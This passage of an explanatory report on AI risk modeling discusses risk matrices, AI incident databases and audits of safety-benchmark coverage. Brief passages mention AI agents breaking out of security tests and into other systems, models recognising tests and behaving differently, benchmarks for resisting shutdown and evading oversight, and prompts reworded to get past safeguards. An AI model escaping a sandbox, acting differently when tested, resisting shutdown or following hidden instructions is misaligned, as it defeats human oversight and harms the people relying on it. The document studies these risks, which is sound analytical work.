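Chin assigned no probabilities or severities, so his work can't rank the risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds such estimates to scenarios like his, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Two standard tools for this are fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which trace one failure forward to its possible results.

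The calculation for a simple path works like the one for the warfarin patients. Suppose that 50 criminal groups a year try to use an AI model to attack hospitals (all of these numbers are invented):

1. The model helps 40% of them instead of refusing, which leaves 20 groups.
2. 10% of those get into a hospital's network, which leaves 2.
3. The hospital fails to contain 25% of the break-ins, which leaves 0.5 serious attacks a year.

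If serious attacks occur once every two years on average and each costs $20 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the attacks are also independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39%.

The steps also show what would help most. If the developer halved the share of groups that the model helps, serious attacks would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 a year. If better backups cut the share of uncontained break-ins from 25% to 5%, serious attacks would fall to 0.1 a year. A single estimate of "39%" would not allow this comparison. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that building such a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks.

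It doesn't make the numbers reliable, though. If each of the four estimates behind the 0.5 attacks (the number of groups and the three percentages) were too low by a factor of two, the true rate would be 16 times higher. The steps may also depend on one another, since groups skilled enough to get into a network are probably harder to contain. For biological weapons, even the first step is in dispute. Chin cites a review that found no support for the claim that public language models significantly increase the risk, and a study that found recent models could give significant guidance.

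Chin's precedent for a biological attack is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. They show that such an attack can happen, but they are little help in estimating the chance of one that kills a million.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) found that most existing work treats scenarios and estimates separately, and it recommends combining them. It also notes that general-purpose AI has too many possible uses for anyone to list every scenario. A pathway model therefore covers only the risk from paths its builders thought of, which may be much lower than the total. The Delphi experts could allow for paths that nobody had described, but there is no way to tell how well they did so.

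### Why many analysts distrust risk matrices

Organisations that need a quick ranking often use a risk matrix. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, then combine the two ratings, commonly by multiplying them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity and traffic-light colours, and notes that people recommend them especially when data is scarce. AI risk seems like an obvious use for them.

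The trouble is that the ratings are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not the distances between the levels. Suppose that a likelihood of 2 means a chance of 1–10%, a 3 means 10–50%, and severity follows the financial levels in the Delphi study:

| | Chance | Loss | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 45% | $2 million | 3 × 3 | 9 | $0.9 million |
| Risk B | 9% | $9 billion | 2 × 4 | 8 | $810 million |

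The matrix ranks A first, although B's expected loss is 900 times larger. This is mainly because each step up in severity adds one point while the loss grows about a hundredfold.

The ranking can also depend on the direction of the scale. Some organisations use 1 for the worst rating, so the lowest score is the most urgent. A would then still score 3 × 3 = 9, but B would score 4 × 2 = 8 and rank first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports an example from Reidar Bratvold, a professor of petroleum engineering. In a drilling assessment, one scale gave "severe losses" priority over preventing a blowout, and reversing the scale changed the order.

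Bratvold also criticised matrices because small changes to the boundaries between levels can change the ranking. The Delphi study had a similar problem with its boundaries. After survey testers objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss, the team raised it to $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare, it can lead to decisions that are worse than random. This pattern is common in lists of AI risks, which include both everyday insults and engineered pandemics. Cox also noted that there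 was little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

Risk matrices are still used despite these criticisms. A study summarised by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, searched one oil and gas industry database for papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated them. It found 30 papers with distinct examples, all from 2000 or later.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices as very effective for presenting data and getting quick results in a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. A hospital's staff might reasonably use one to start a discussion about which AI risks deserve attention. They should then estimate the chances and losses for the serious ones directly, since they already need some idea of both to choose the ratings.

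The Delphi study avoided the worst of these problems because its experts gave probabilities for each level of severity, but its mean severity scores are still calculated as if the levels were evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm. The financial cost of the first would be at most $100 million, while the expected cost of the second would be at least $50 billion. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore more useful than the mean scores for deciding which risks could do the most damage, even though those probabilities are uncertain.

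## Do the risks most written about match the incidents that occur?

Nobody can check the experts' forecasts until 2030, but we can already compare the catalogued risks with harms that have happened. They match only in part. Fraud makes up a large and growing share of reported incidents, while job losses, inequality and environmental damage are common in the literature but rarely appear among the incidents. Part of this gap comes from how incident databases collect cases.

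### How a harm gets into a database

Three large public databases record AI incidents, and all depend heavily on the news: the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains; AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), an open repository; and the OECD's monitor. The database sizes in the table come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) and, for AIAAIC, from Golpayegani and colleagues.

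| Database | How it collects cases | What it counts | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The public and experts submit reports, which editors review | An "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | It documents cases that the media have covered | Incidents and wider "issues", including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing | Over 2,200 incidents |
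| OECD monitor | It gathers news from around the world in near real time | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Each database's definitions affect which harms it can include. If a publisher gradually replaced its translators with software over three years, the AIID might not include the case because it is hard to call an "event", but it would fit AIAAIC's interest in lost jobs. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which pooled articles from all three databases, warns that such differences may cause inconsistencies when people compare the databases directly.

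Counts also depend on how editors group reports. By March 2026 the AIID had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, or about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The AIID classes similar events involving the same system as *variants* and harms that are only anticipated as *issues*.

Some cases are still hard to count. If a scammer uses one cloned voice to call 500 families, an editor could record one incident or 500. The AIID sometimes groups related events under one title, while the OECD's monitor tends to record combined stories alongside the separate events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by the AIID's editors, concludes that uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and extent is unavoidable.

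The larger problem is that news coverage is selective. Richards, Benn and Zilka point out in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that journalists tend to report surprising or controversial incidents. Only a very small fraction of those reach the AIID, and almost all the reports are in English. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents and China for 6%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AI incidents are unlikely to be eight times as common in the United States as in China.

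Famous companies also get more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Part of the reason must be that so many people use ChatGPT, but a mistake by ChatGPT is also more likely to be reported than the same mistake by an obscure chatbot.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

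The MIT AI Incident Tracker (the Tracker) classifies the AIID's incidents with the Repository's two taxonomies, which makes a direct comparison possible. The AIID also hosts other schemes, including one from CSET that classifies harms and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures that classifies technical causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the main difference between such schemes as whether they classify why an incident occurred or what harm it caused.

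Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model reads the raw reports of each incident in the Tracker and assigns the causal and domain labels. The model also rates the severity of several types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using a scale based on CSET's work. The Tracker covered 1,600 incidents by late 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

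The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of how accurately eight language models classify incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then settled their disagreements to reach a consensus. The models classified the same ten, and the team compared each model's agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' initial agreement with each other.

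The reviewers agreed poorly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, which the team calls "fair". Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models reached the human level on severity, domain and causal labels straight away. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications after the team rewrote the instructions for labelling the EU AI Act's risk level.

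These results are encouraging but weak. With ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement by ten percentage points. The team also rewrote the instructions using the same ten incidents it then scored the models on, and it plans to test the instructions on new incidents.

The human level is also an easy standard to meet. If two reviewers agree on six of the ten incidents, and each reviewer's answer is adopted for two of the other four, each reviewer matches the consensus on eight. A model would reach the human level by matching the consensus on only six, the number on which the reviewers first agreed.

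The labels also seem to have changed between versions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of about 1,200 incidents in the AI Act's high-risk class on an older dashboard. Its latest figure is 26%. If that covers all 1,600 incidents, the number of high-risk incidents stayed at about 420 while the database grew by 400. It is much more likely that the model relabelled some old incidents than that almost none of the new ones were high-risk.

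### Comparing the literature with the incidents

The most detailed published breakdown covers 988 incidents, which the AI Incident Database displays with labels from Mylius's tool. It gives counts for the five most common domains. Each incident has one domain, so the remaining 40 must belong to the other two domains.

| Domain | Share of catalogued risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors & misuse | 16% | 29% |
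| AI system safety, failures & limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Discrimination & toxicity | 14% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 11% |
| Privacy & security | 13% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic & environmental harms | 26% (7% and 19%) | 4% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harms show the largest shortfall among the incidents, making up 19% of the catalogued risks but at most 4% of the incidents. Malicious use shows the largest excess, which has grown. On the older Tracker dashboard, which came after this breakdown, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Most of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up about 27% of all incidents.

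Timing may explain part of the excess. Nearly two thirds of the Repository's frameworks date from 2023 and 2024. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Authors writing in 2023 had seen far fewer such incidents.

The two figures of 26% for AI system safety reflect different mixes of risks. Of the 261 incidents in that domain, 253 involve systems that were incapable or unreliable. Only eight involve any of the domain's other risks, including AI systems that pursue their own goals, which about half of the frameworks mention. Fraud and disinformation account for all but six of the 283 malicious-use incidents, so at most six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, although 60% of frameworks mention that subdomain and experts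 rated it among the most severe.

The causal labels also differ.

| Label | Value | Catalogued risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

"Other" is almost absent from the incidents because a news report usually describes somebody doing something on a particular day, whereas a framework can warn of "unfair outcomes" without naming a cause. The low share of pre-deployment incidents is also unsurprising, since a flaw in an unreleased system seldom becomes news before it harms somebody. In the latest version, about half of the incidents are classified as intentional, which is closer to the share in the literature than in earlier versions.

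The share of incidents attributed to AI is probably too high. The model labelled 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as "Human" and 8 as "Other", so it must have attributed at least 127 intentional incidents to AI systems. Few of those can involve an AI system with its own goals, because that subdomain and three others together account for only eight incidents. Many are probably scams or deepfakes that people made deliberately, which the Repository's coders would usually have labelled "Human".

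### What other incident data show

*RiskNet* is a useful check because it draws on a much larger body of news, less of it in English. The team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications used keywords and language models to find 777,100 reports about AI risk among 683 million records. They kept the 264,776 that described a specific event, with an actor, an AI system, a type of incident and at least a time or a place. About two thirds of the reports they kept came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news stories about AI.

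Next, the team worked out which reports described the same event. If a program groups matching reports A and B, then adds C because it matches B, the group can end up covering different events. This method produced a single group of more than 260,000 reports. The team therefore required each new report to match every report already in its group, which gave 54,386 incidents.

That total is probably too high. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the method found 476, or 1.36 times as many. If it splits incidents in the full collection to the same extent, the true number is about 40,000.

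A fine-tuned language model then gave each incident one or more domain tags and one of the eight causal types left after excluding "Other". On the test set, it chose the right entity 80% of the time, the right intent 78% and the right timing 94%. If its errors on the three were unrelated, it would get all of them right for about 59% of incidents. The 94% overstates how well the model classifies timing, because its F1 score there was only 0.34. Such a gap between accuracy and F1 usually means a model does well on the common label and badly on the rare ones.

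The most common subdomains in the two sources compare as follows:

| Subdomain | Frameworks that mention it | AIID incidents | *RiskNet* incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 26% | 20% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 12% | Under 6% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 11% | 11% |
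| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 9% | Under 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Under 1% | 18% |

The first column can only show how common a risk is relative to others, because one framework can mention many risks.

Unreliable systems, fraud and false information are common in both sets of incidents, despite the difference in languages and methods. Cyberattacks and weapons are the second most common subdomain in *RiskNet* but nearly absent from the AIID's breakdown. Newspapers may cover armed drones and AI-assisted hacking that few people submit to the AIID, or one of the models may have misclassified cases. *RiskNet*'s model did noticeably worse on rare subdomains than on common ones. Neither figure is a good basis for judging whether frameworks overemphasize weapons until somebody reads a sample of the cases.

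*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers both frameworks and incidents for AI agents, meaning systems that can use tools and act on their own. Two language models independently coded 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, including the Repository's first version, and 30 AIID incidents from 2025 and 2026 against 20 candidate characteristics of agents. The paper is mainly about how an organisation can judge a change to an agent before making it, and it builds on six of the characteristics, such as approval gates that stop risky actions and state shared by several agents.

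The study by Zhao and colleagues doesn't test whether frameworks and incidents agree. It selected characteristics that either the sources or the incidents named often, so one that only the frameworks discussed could still qualify. Zhao and colleagues also required their own mathematical framework to have a result about each characteristic, which they acknowledge is partly circular. They published the list of sources and the incident numbers, so other researchers could recode the sources and incidents and make the comparison.

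### When does a mismatch show misplaced attention?

If an incident database contains hundreds of AI-assisted frauds, such frauds clearly happen. A low count of some other harm is weaker evidence, because the harm may be rare, nobody may have reported it, or the database may have been unable to record it.

Incident databases built from news reports will miss a larger share of discrimination than of deepfakes, though it's hard to say how much larger. A woman whose bank uses a biased model to refuse her a loan may not know that a model was involved, or that men with the same income got loans. Finding out takes an investigator with many applicants' records. A deepfake of a politician, by contrast, is meant to be seen, and the politician will complain.

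Diffuse harms are even harder to assess from incident records. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident in the Tracker has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. That is very little evidence about emissions from data centres, which build up continuously without any single event that a journalist could report as an incident. Assessing AI's effect on emissions requires electricity data, and assessing its effect on wages requires labour statistics.

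Incident records cannot include catastrophes that have not yet happened. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. If the same rate had applied over the past ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would still have been 0.785², or about 62%. A decade without one is therefore weak evidence against the estimate, and weaker still because AI systems were far less capable for most of that time.

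However, smaller events can be informative. The break-ins by AI agents during security tests in 2026 did little damage compared with a catastrophe, but they showed that agents can get out of a test and into other people's systems. There are few such cases, so they would hardly affect the percentages in the tables.

A low incident count can even mean that attention to a risk prevented incidents. If developers read warnings that chatbots could help people make explosives, and then train their chatbots to refuse, fewer incidents will occur. Someone who compared only the counts might conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

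A mismatch is better evidence of neglect when the harm is a distinct event that victims notice and report, when it is common in more than one source, and when many frameworks that ought to include it don't. Fraud meets these conditions best. It is one of the most common subdomains in both the AIID and *RiskNet*, yet only 37% of frameworks include it. A bank that used a framework that omits fraud as its general checklist would miss a risk its customers already face.

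That justifies adding fraud to the checklist but not removing anything else, because none of these figures shows that frameworks pay too much attention to a particular risk. A doctored video of a celebrity and a fatal car crash also each count as one incident in these figures. Severity ratings could correct for that, but only if people reading the same reports agree more than the Tracker's reviewers did.

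### The AI Risk Navigator

Until 2026, anyone who wanted to compare these sources had to search several databases. The AI Risk Navigator, which Michaels and colleagues introduced in April of that year, organises them by the Repository's domains and subdomains. Each subdomain's page starts with a definition and a few main findings, followed by the entries from each database. A search for "facial recognition" also returns results from all of the databases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the site also connects expert assessments and proposed safeguards.

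Michaels and colleagues suggest that researchers use it to find domains with many academic entries but few incidents, or the reverse. This is a good way to find questions, but a gap could have any of the causes above. The site doesn't combine the databases into a single score, which would look authoritative but mostly reflect how each database chose its contents. Michaels and colleagues say they were selective about which comparisons to show.

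The Tracker puts each incident in a single domain, even if it belongs in several. This acknowledged limitation is easy to fix. The case of the woman who followed a chatbot's advice about warfarin and ibuprofen could supply entries for five subdomains in the Repository, including competitive dynamics and overreliance. In the Tracker, her case would count once, probably under false information, so human-computer interaction looks rarer among incidents than it is. The June 2026 update suggests having the model score how relevant every domain is to each incident, which would let a case like hers count in more than one domain.

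## Do safety benchmarks test the risks that the frameworks list?

Incident records contain only harms that have already happened. Safety benchmarks let developers look for some harms earlier, but they cover the catalogued risks very unevenly. Most test a model's reply to a single message, for example whether it is biased, toxic or false. Far fewer test what AI agents do, and almost none can measure how AI affects its users over months or changes an economy.

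A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's responses. BBQ, for example, tests for social bias with questions that lack the information needed to answer them. A question might say that a young man and an old man went into a phone shop, and ask which man was bad with technology. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

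A *coverage audit* compares safety benchmarks with a list of risks. Auditors collect benchmarks, assign each question or whole benchmark to a category in a taxonomy, check some of the assignments, and count the tests in each category. An early audit, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), found few or no tests for several areas of risk. Later audits have used much larger collections of benchmarks.

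### An audit against the EU's code of practice

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and nine propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as discriminating.

They chose benchmarks by reading the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and noting which tests the companies reported. They kept five that might be relevant to the code's categories and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

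The collection had too many questions to sort by hand, so researchers used a language model. They first labelled 597 questions themselves, then gave the same questions to three models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their labels most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and they used it to label the whole collection. A question could fall into several categories.

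| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing multiple modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
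| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Collusion and conflict between AI systems also had a count of zero. Some counts differ slightly between the paper's tables (another table gives 106,680 for hallucination), but not by enough to matter.

The zeros for evading oversight and self-replication are worrying because both are central to fears of losing control of AI. But most of the six benchmarks are not safety tests. MMLU, which supplies 59% of the questions, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, which are unlikely to reveal whether a model hides things from its supervisors. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio's tests of biological risks, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The shortage of questions on weapons is therefore partly due to their choice of benchmarks.

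They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo, and limit their conclusion to the evidence that companies commonly publish. That conclusion is probably right, since a regulator who had only these six scores would learn almost nothing about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

### Audits of tests built for safety

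Researchers have also built many tests specifically for safety. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. The researchers listed 44 datasets on a website, added 51 from suggestions, and found the other 49 by following references. They did not use a keyword search because it would return thousands of results and still miss relevant datasets that never mention "safety", a weakness similar to that of the Repository's search.

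The review sorts the 144 datasets by purpose. Of these, 53 cover several aspects of safety, 33 cover social bias, 25 cover one narrow aspect of safety such as flattery, 23 concern a model's values, and ten have other purposes. English is the only language in 113 of them, and very few contain people's natural conversations with AI models. The review covers only text, so it can't show whether good tests for deepfakes exist.

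Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they test. The best-understood group contains 170 benchmarks (81%), which test for known risks in predetermined ways, for instance with a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new versions of a known problem, for example by rewriting a prompt until it gets past a model's safeguards. Five cover problems that are well documented in other research but rarely appear in safety tests, and two can reveal failures that nobody anticipated.

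This criticism of benchmarks is fair, but risk frameworks also contain only risks that somebody has thought of. Benchmarks that matched the Repository perfectly would therefore probably have much the same imbalance.

AI agents need their own safety tests because they can take harmful actions, such as deleting a company's files, that a chatbot can only describe. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 agent benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and assigned each to one or more of ten risk categories. They rated coverage of multi-agent risks as high and coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high, whereas Prandi and colleagues had found almost no coverage of either.

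The two results are compatible. Nine of the 40 benchmarks test how several agents behave together, and six test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. So tests exist for some of the "zero" categories, but a few appeared only after the earlier audit, and developers did not commonly report them.

The ratings measure how many risks the benchmarks cover more than how thoroughly they test them. In the agent audit, 34 of the 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simplified environment, and only five use more realistic conditions. Li and colleagues report that realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks, so many existing scores may overstate safety. One researcher made their assignments. Three language models checked the resulting table and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but the paper warns that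 seeing the existing answers probably influenced the models.

### What developers report

Developers use only a small part of the open safety datasets that researchers have built. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading language models as of July 2024. Developers reported no safety evaluation for 13 of them, and for 11 of the other 16 they relied at least partly on undisclosed data. In total, they reported results on only 14 open datasets. The most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ.

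In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) audited 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

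Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, since most outside studies were included because they evaluated one of the seven subjects, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test could still get a 3 if the report explained it fully.

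Developers reported much less about their environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023, although they had been able to provide the information before. Interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models suggest why. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that companies focus on toxic content because it could damage their reputation, and find bias and unequal performance less pressing. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders can do little about this because they don't know whom the company hired.

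### Writing a benchmark from a taxonomy

Another way to close gaps is to start from the list of risks and write tests for each one. *AIR-Bench 2024* does this for the 314 risk types in AIR 2024, which come from government rules and company policies. The paper first maps three earlier safety benchmarks to AIR 2024's 45 broader categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight other benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three had a test for automated decision-making, although the EU, the United States and China all regulate it.

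They then used language models to draft five to ten requests for each risk type, and people edited the drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of those models, rewrote the edited requests in unusual dialects, or as if an authority had endorsed them, because such changes can get past a model's safeguards. This produced 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each risk type. In one prompt, the model acts as a bank's assistant and must decide on a $50,000 loan for a man, given his credit score, income and debts.

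GPT-4o also scored the answers, with separate instructions for each category. Refusals got 1, ambiguous answers got 0.5, and answers that helped got 0, even if they included a warning. The scores agreed well with human judgements (kappa 0.86). The main result is the *refusal rate*, the share of prompts that a model refused outright.

Across 22 models, refusal rates ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. Models were least likely to refuse requests for advice in fields such as medicine and law. Later versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less often than earlier ones, and their refusal rate fell from over 60% to below 40% in the categories that OpenAI's own policies covered.

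A low refusal rate isn't always a failure. OpenAI's policy allowed tailored medical advice if a qualified professional reviewed it, so a model that helps a doctor draft such advice could comply with the policy and still score 0. A model that refused everything would score 100%, which the benchmark paper acknowledges would not be ideal. The average also gives extra weight to discrimination and privacy, which make up 132 of the 314 types, so a model that handles those two subjects well has a large advantage.

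These scores describe models from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to current ones. Yu and colleagues' worked example uses the benchmark's refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, one of the original 22 models. Refusal rates for newer models would also be harder to interpret because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them than in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests removing the clues that reveal a test, but adds that it isn't clear how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed one.

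### What a count of questions misses

The number of questions on a risk depends heavily on how people write them. HolisticBias, one of the datasets in *SafetyPrompts*, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. If Prandi and colleagues had included it, the share of their questions about bias would have risen from 29% to about 79%, although researchers wrote only 26 templates. MMLU's total is inflated for a different reason. Its creators describe about 16,000 questions, so the 115,700 in the audit almost certainly include practice questions that they supplied for training.

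Mapping can also put questions in the wrong category. The model that sorted the questions assigned 9,502 to processing multiple modalities, far more than to any other capability. According to Prandi and colleagues, most of these contain no images or sound and only describe something visual in words, such as the diagram in a geometry problem. Most of the questions on misalignment with human intentions come from philosophy exams, and a model can pass an ethics exam without behaving ethically.

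Hallucination has a similar problem. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of those questions because the audit treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model that picks the wrong date in a multiple-choice test may not know the right one. The 738 TruthfulQA questions in this category are a better test because they were written to elicit common myths.

The audit's labels for Humanity's Last Exam probably contain another error, which the paper doesn't discuss. The audit labelled 1,852 of the benchmark's questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. A difficult academic question seems unlikely to test the first, and the matching totals suggest that the model gave the same set of labels to a large block of questions. But Prandi and colleagues praise this benchmark as the only one that meaningfully tests harmful use.

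The good kappa scores are weak evidence that the model labels rare categories correctly. If 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the researchers had almost no chance to check whether the model recognises such questions. If the model wrongly labelled one in every 10,000 questions as concerning weapons, it would add about 19 to the category, more than the 17 counted. The only safe conclusion is that questions on weapons are very rare in these six benchmarks.

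The audit's summary by type of risk gives harmful manipulation 88% coverage, but most of that comes from questions on hallucination and bias. The 642 questions on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people make up 0.3% of the collection.

Even questions in the right category may not measure the risk. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading if the test is only weakly linked to what it claims to measure. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% use only single, isolated exchanges and 79% mainly report pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, so on most of them a 2% failure rate could mean either rude replies or instructions for a weapon.

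Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four agent benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so this doesn't show that any of them is bad. A model that refuses a criminal's request may still obey malicious instructions hidden in an email, so a company can't choose the "safest" model from a single score.

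Two models with the same benchmark score can pose quite different risks to the public, because risk also depends on how many people are exposed. In a trial by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses to American teenagers' messages about suicide attempts in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. Those shares are rough proxies, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

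### Risks that need other kinds of evidence

The table compares how often the Repository's frameworks mention a risk with what the audits found. The last column is a judgement about which evidence would be most useful.

| Risk | Frameworks that mention it | What the audits found | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 56,249 questions, nearly all from BBQ | Prompts, and records of real decisions |
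| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 48 questions directly on these capabilities | Expert tasks, and agents in realistic settings |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 6 of 40 agent benchmarks test agents' own tendencies | Agents that can act over many steps |
| Power centralisation | 41% | Outside the scope of Reuel and colleagues | Data on markets, ownership and government use |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Developers' reporting fell after 2023 | Data on electricity, water and hardware |
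| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | Few tests of long, everyday conversations | Studies that follow users over time |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 of 40 agent benchmarks use several agents | Groups of interacting agents |

One reason for the pattern is that agents take more work to test. A developer can send thousands of single prompts to a model in an afternoon and have another model score the replies. Testing an agent requires tools, files and accounts that it can safely damage. One agent benchmark, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the tools instead, which cuts the time for a test from about eight hours to 15 minutes. But when people checked the failures it found, they judged about 31% unrealistic.

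Some harms develop too slowly for either kind of test. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to answer every difficult email from his boss. Each reply is sensible and would pass a benchmark, but after a year he no longer trusts himself to answer one alone. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that tests spanning several messages are scarce, and that most of them assume a malicious user, which this man is not. Finding the problem would take a study that followed people like him and compared them with people who didn't use a chatbot.

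Model benchmarks are poorly suited to testing concentration of power. A benchmark can test whether a model will help somebody rig an election, which is one way to gain power, but not whether three companies control most of the world's AI or whether a government has replaced the officials who might have disobeyed it. Those facts depend on who owns and uses AI, and could be the same whatever the model outputs. Excellent safety scores might even make the problem worse if they led every bank and ministry to buy from one supplier. Reuel and colleagues leave "authority concentration" out of their audit of models because they treat it as an effect on society that depends on deployment.

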